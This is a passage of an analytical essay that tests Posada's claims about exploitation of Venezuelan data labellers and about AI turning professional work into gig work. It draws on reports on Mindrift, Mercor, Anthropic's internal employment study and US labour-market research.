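The obvious objection to Posada's account of extraction is that the workers chose these jobs. They earned dollars while their own currency was collapsing, and many had no better option. Defenders of low-paid factory work in poor countries have long argued similarly that such work should be compared with the jobs people would otherwise have, and that eliminating it doesn't give them better ones.

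Much of the evidence for this comes from Posada himself. The average of $20 a week was far above the Venezuelan minimum wage. Rodrigo, a Clickrating worker, quit his job as an information technology consultant because the platforms were his only way to earn dollars. Juan liked working at his own pace, at home with his family. In the abstract of *Navigating Digital Currencies* (2024), Posada called the platforms a "viable opportunity" for many Venezuelans. Posada and colleagues also studied better terms at Remotasks, which suggest that the company saw some reason to compete for workers even in a deep crisis.

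Other kinds of platform work in Venezuela raise the same issue. A report by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, is based on a survey of delivery workers and drivers in Caracas. It compares app work with a formal job market that has few openings and poor incentives. The foundation still wants policies that recognise and protect app workers.

Posada accepts that the platforms help people survive. He and Miceli write that platforms and outsourcing companies let many workers get around the limits of their local job markets. They object that workers then become dependent on an income the platform can stop at any time, so they obey instructions they disagree with and don't complain about missing pay. The work also offers them little chance of a better wage, further education or a secure future.

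The Argentine outsourcing company, for example, paid the legal minimum, $1.70 an hour in 2019, and its workers were satisfied. One, Nati, said she now had "a desk, a future". But a project manager said the company preferred not to hire candidates who seemed likely to find a job elsewhere. The manager presented this as a way of helping people whom others wouldn't employ, and it probably did help them, though it also gave the company workers who would find it hard to leave.

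Posada makes a stronger case about the treatment of workers than about development. Juan may have been better off joining the platform, but it still treated him unfairly when it kept two weeks of his pay without an explanation. Posada and Miceli also claim that this system "hinders efforts for sustainable development". To establish that, they would need to compare places where the platforms arrived with similar places where they didn't, which they can't do through interviews. Posada also needs to address the possibility that better conditions would raise costs and drive some of the work away.

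### What he would change

In the AI Now essay, Posada asks for fair work principles, guaranteed rights and recognition of what data workers contribute. He adds that AI can't be called transparent while the industry silences hundreds of workers. These are aims more than policies, as he doesn't propose a minimum rate of pay or a procedure for challenging a ban in the essay.

The 2022 paper is more practical. Miceli and Posada want clients to tell workers what the data is for and to include examples that show why the task matters. Workers at the Argentine company said this would help them do the job better. Miceli and Posada also recommend treating data workers as technology workers, like engineers, and cite the Alphabet Workers Union, which admits contractors. They suggest that other platforms add comment boxes like Clickrating's so workers can report mistakes in the instructions.

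Much of this appeals to the clients' own interests. All the machine learning practitioners whom Miceli and Posada interviewed said that platforms were cheaper than outsourcing companies but that the companies produced better data. Miceli and Posada argue that improving conditions might therefore cost less than correcting biased datasets later. This could persuade some clients, though only eight practitioners took part. They credited the better results to stable teams and direct contact with managers, which a platform could still lack after raising its pay.

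Posada is least specific about pay and enforcement. Explaining a task to workers takes little effort, and a client might do it voluntarily. A platform has much less reason to return withheld wages or give up its power to ban people without explanation. He has called for international regulation, but neither the essay nor the paper specifies who would hear an appeal from a worker in Venezuela against a company in the United States.

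## What does he say about AI and professional jobs?

In late 2026 Posada extended his argument about Venezuelan labellers to professionals in rich countries in an opinion piece for Rest of World, "AI isn't replacing your job. It's turning it into low-paid gig work". In a post about the piece, he compared pay offers for expert AI training work, in which doctors, lawyers and other specialists write, correct or grade material for AI models. Cardiologists in the United States could get up to $180 an hour, while work in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, paid up to $7.50. He added that the platforms then cut their rates.

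The higher figure is 24 times the lower one, but the two differ in profession as well as country, and a cardiologist would probably earn more than a general language worker in either place. Location does affect pay at Mindrift, a platform that recruits "AI tutors" around the world and bases its rates partly on local living costs, according to Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025). But pay also varies widely within one country. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally of public listings by the job board AITraining.jobs, shows that in late 2026 one platform advertised a median of $300 an hour for roles in law, medicine and finance that were open to US residents, and another advertised $24.

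Posada's claim about falling rates is harder to check. The job board's figures cover only 28 days, and the cuts he documented, on Hive and Remotasks, affected labellers. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the Mindrift reporters that pay gets worse as more people join, even for the most skilled. Her comment fits his account, but she was speaking about data work in general.

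Doctors and lawyers came up again in November, when Posada discussed his book on the Tech Policy Press podcast. Introducing the episode, the host, Hendrix, summarised him as arguing that AI's promise of freedom "both to work and from work" has yet to reach most people, as gig-style terms spread "even to doctors and lawyers". The quoted phrases are Hendrix's wording rather than Posada's.

The claim that expert AI training is gig work is easy to confuse with the claim in the Rest of World headline, that existing jobs are turning into gigs. For example, a hospital doctor who grades chatbot answers on Sundays has taken a gig but still has the hospital job.

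### What Anthropic found among its own staff

Posada says the Guardian consulted him for its 23 October 2026 article on how AI is changing work inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. That doesn't mean he agrees with Anthropic's report, published a week earlier.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior staff. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the report at length, juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires after early 2025, and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff.

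These figures are shares, and Anthropic tripled in size in a year. A company that hired 27 juniors among 100 technical recruits, then 27 among 300, would show the same fall from 27 to 9 per cent without hiring fewer juniors. There is better evidence that AI reduced demand for staff in an April 2026 survey, where about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

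The work also changed. By August, the AI agents that employees directed were running for six hours for every hour of staff time, and they produced far more than anyone could read. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) cites the most extreme figure, which is that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read one week's output, though a week has 168. Employees therefore spend more time on what the report calls "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents and checking what they do. In the infrastructure group, this takes up an estimated 29 per cent of working time.

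Hiring managers now value judgement and autonomy more, and technical expertise less. Hochstein finds the result "both unsurprising and depressing", because an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors.

Little of this resembles gig work. Anthropic's employees have salaries, and many own stock in the company. The closest parallel is in its support departments, where the company kept its clerical staff small partly by outsourcing the handling of requests, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary of the report. The people who lose most are those who are never hired, and Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that protections for existing staff "will not benefit those not hired to begin with". They don't trace where those people went, so readers can't tell from the report whether any of them ended up doing gig work.

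### Is expert AI training gig work?

AI companies want specialists because many kinds of professional work are hard to check automatically. A computer can test whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or advertisement is good. Developers have paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in detail, according to 科技迷M (2026) in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them").

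The article follows Katya, a former journalist who moved into content marketing and lost that work to ChatGPT. A recruitment post offering at least $45 an hour led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data and has about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. After an AI system interviewed her, she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

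Katya joined several hundred people writing questions a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they spent hours writing an ideal answer and a long list of criteria for judging other answers. Nobody told them whose model they were training. Katya liked the work and thought it paid well, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

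The first-person essay *I Work in Hollywood* describes a project that ended similarly, with the organisers closing its chat channels and documents within a couple of hours. A team leader told the writer that these were "tasks", not jobs, and that she should treat them as a bonus. Mercor says publicly that contractors choose when and how much to work. That may suit someone with a salary, but contractors can't work when there are no tasks.

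The Mindrift investigation shows that this affects more than a few unlucky people. Between mid-March and mid-July 2025, reporters collected more than 5,770 of the company's job advertisements, which covered 62 countries but used only 238 titles. "Freelance English Editor" and "Freelance English Proofreader", for example, had identical descriptions and requirements. Mindrift told the reporters that these were "gigs", not jobs. It paid for each task workers completed accurately, and some recruits waited weeks or months for a task.

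Tasneem, a South African worker, described a project called "Elephant", for which people had to post an elephant emoji to show their interest, and anyone too slow got nothing. When Mindrift celebrated reaching 10,000 members on its Discord server, she saw this as bad news because there was "definitely not enough work for 10,000 people". Blessing, a Nigerian worker, spent nearly three months on tests and another month waiting for a task. The company later blocked her account for breaking a rule it never identified, and she lost about $140.

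Mindrift replied that the supply of tasks fluctuates and that some people start immediately. It said it needs a large pool because contributors typically work only a few hours a week, and that it advertises in many places so people there can apply. This reasonably explains the repeated advertisements, which are weak evidence of deception by themselves. But it also confirms that the company recruits people before it has work for them.

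High hourly rates are compatible with all this. A cardiologist who gets three hours of work a week at $180 an hour earns $540 a week, which is generous as extra income but low as a cardiologist's salary. According to an article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, workers in rich countries with doctorates or similar qualifications can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour on specialised tasks, but such tasks are rare. Most of the workers interviewed for the article did general labelling, normally for A$6 a day or less.

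Posada is right that expert AI training is gig work, and one of the companies uses the word "gig". "Low-paid" is much less accurate for the best specialist tasks, though it may fit what some specialists earn over a month.

### Are existing jobs turning into gigs?

Katya's story nearly matches the Rest of World headline, except that AI had already replaced much of her old work when she began training it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who do this work, along with full-time employees who do it in their spare time. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters doing it too. These accounts show that some professionals move from jobs to gigs, but not how many do or how often AI is the reason.

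Writing projects on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, fell by 32 per cent in 2025, the steepest drop of any category, according to Newswav's *What AI cost one Filipino freelance writer*. Data annotation and labelling rose by 220 per cent, according to a separate Upwork report. These figures don't show whether writers became labellers, because neither tracks individual people, and a small category can grow by 220 per cent without absorbing many writers. Writers on Upwork were already freelancers, so any who did move swapped one kind of gig for another, perhaps at much lower pay, since tasks on Remotasks paid $1 to $6 an hour.

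The strongest evidence on regular employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest US payroll company and found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, while experienced workers' employment held steady. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19 per cent. The drop was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them. That sounds more like replacement, which the headline denies, than a change of contract. But payroll records don't show what young people are doing instead of these jobs, and some may well be working through Mercor.

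Research on wages doesn't fit the claim about professionals very well either. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, July 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on how people used Claude. In the most exposed occupations, it found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was greatest for the lowest earners and not significant for top earners, whose wages would be an obvious place to look for signs that AI was already turning well-paid professions into low-paid gigs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that companies adjusted mainly through jobs rather than pay, so the effects of AI on the labour market are still far from settled.

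Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote its workplace report, concluded in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Fortune, 2026). He was describing the whole economy, and a small group of professionals could lose secure work without affecting a national average. Posada's concern about job quality has wider support as a forecast. *The AI labor apocalypse is on hold (for now)* (Pérez, 2026) reports that experts expect AI to change the nature of jobs more than their number, and that they warn of a growing gap between the best and worst paid.

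The claim about expert AI training is therefore much better supported than the claim about existing jobs. To support the second claim, Posada would need to show employers replacing salaried posts with contractors who do the same work, or follow a large number of professionals from salaried posts into contract work.

### From a Venezuelan teacher to an American cardiologist

Many of the Venezuelans were professionals too, including Fuentes, the engineer, and Rogelio, the computer science teacher, so education alone doesn't separate the two groups. Casilli told the Mindrift reporters that in more than ten years of research he had met data workers with master's degrees and doctorates who were training very basic systems. He doubts that the industry has changed as much as its advertisements for experts suggest.

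Whether someone can afford to refuse the work matters more. Posada attributes the platforms' power to economic instability, and a cardiologist with a hospital post can ignore an insulting offer or complain about a missing payment more easily than Katya could. A few days after she lost her first project, Mercor offered her another at the weekend, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. She earned far more than the Venezuelans, but she depended on the platform for some of the same reasons.

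Scarce skills also give a specialist some bargaining power. A platform that needs an American cardiologist can't simply recruit in a poorer country, as it can for many labelling tasks. Mindrift's pool is a way of limiting this power, since the company advertises that it can supply 50 vetted cybersecurity experts. Writers have less bargaining power than doctors because far more people can do their work.

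Legal protection is only a limited advantage. Employment law protects the cardiologist's hospital job, but generally not work done for a platform as an independent contractor. An American contractor has a better chance of pursuing an American company for unpaid money than a worker in Venezuela or Nigeria does, but few people anywhere would hire a lawyer over $140, the amount Blessing lost.

The Venezuelan research is therefore most relevant to professionals who have lost their main income, and much less relevant to those topping up a salary. Nobody has established how many are in each group. Posada asked the Venezuelans how much of their household income came from the platforms, and asking the Americans the same question would be a good start.
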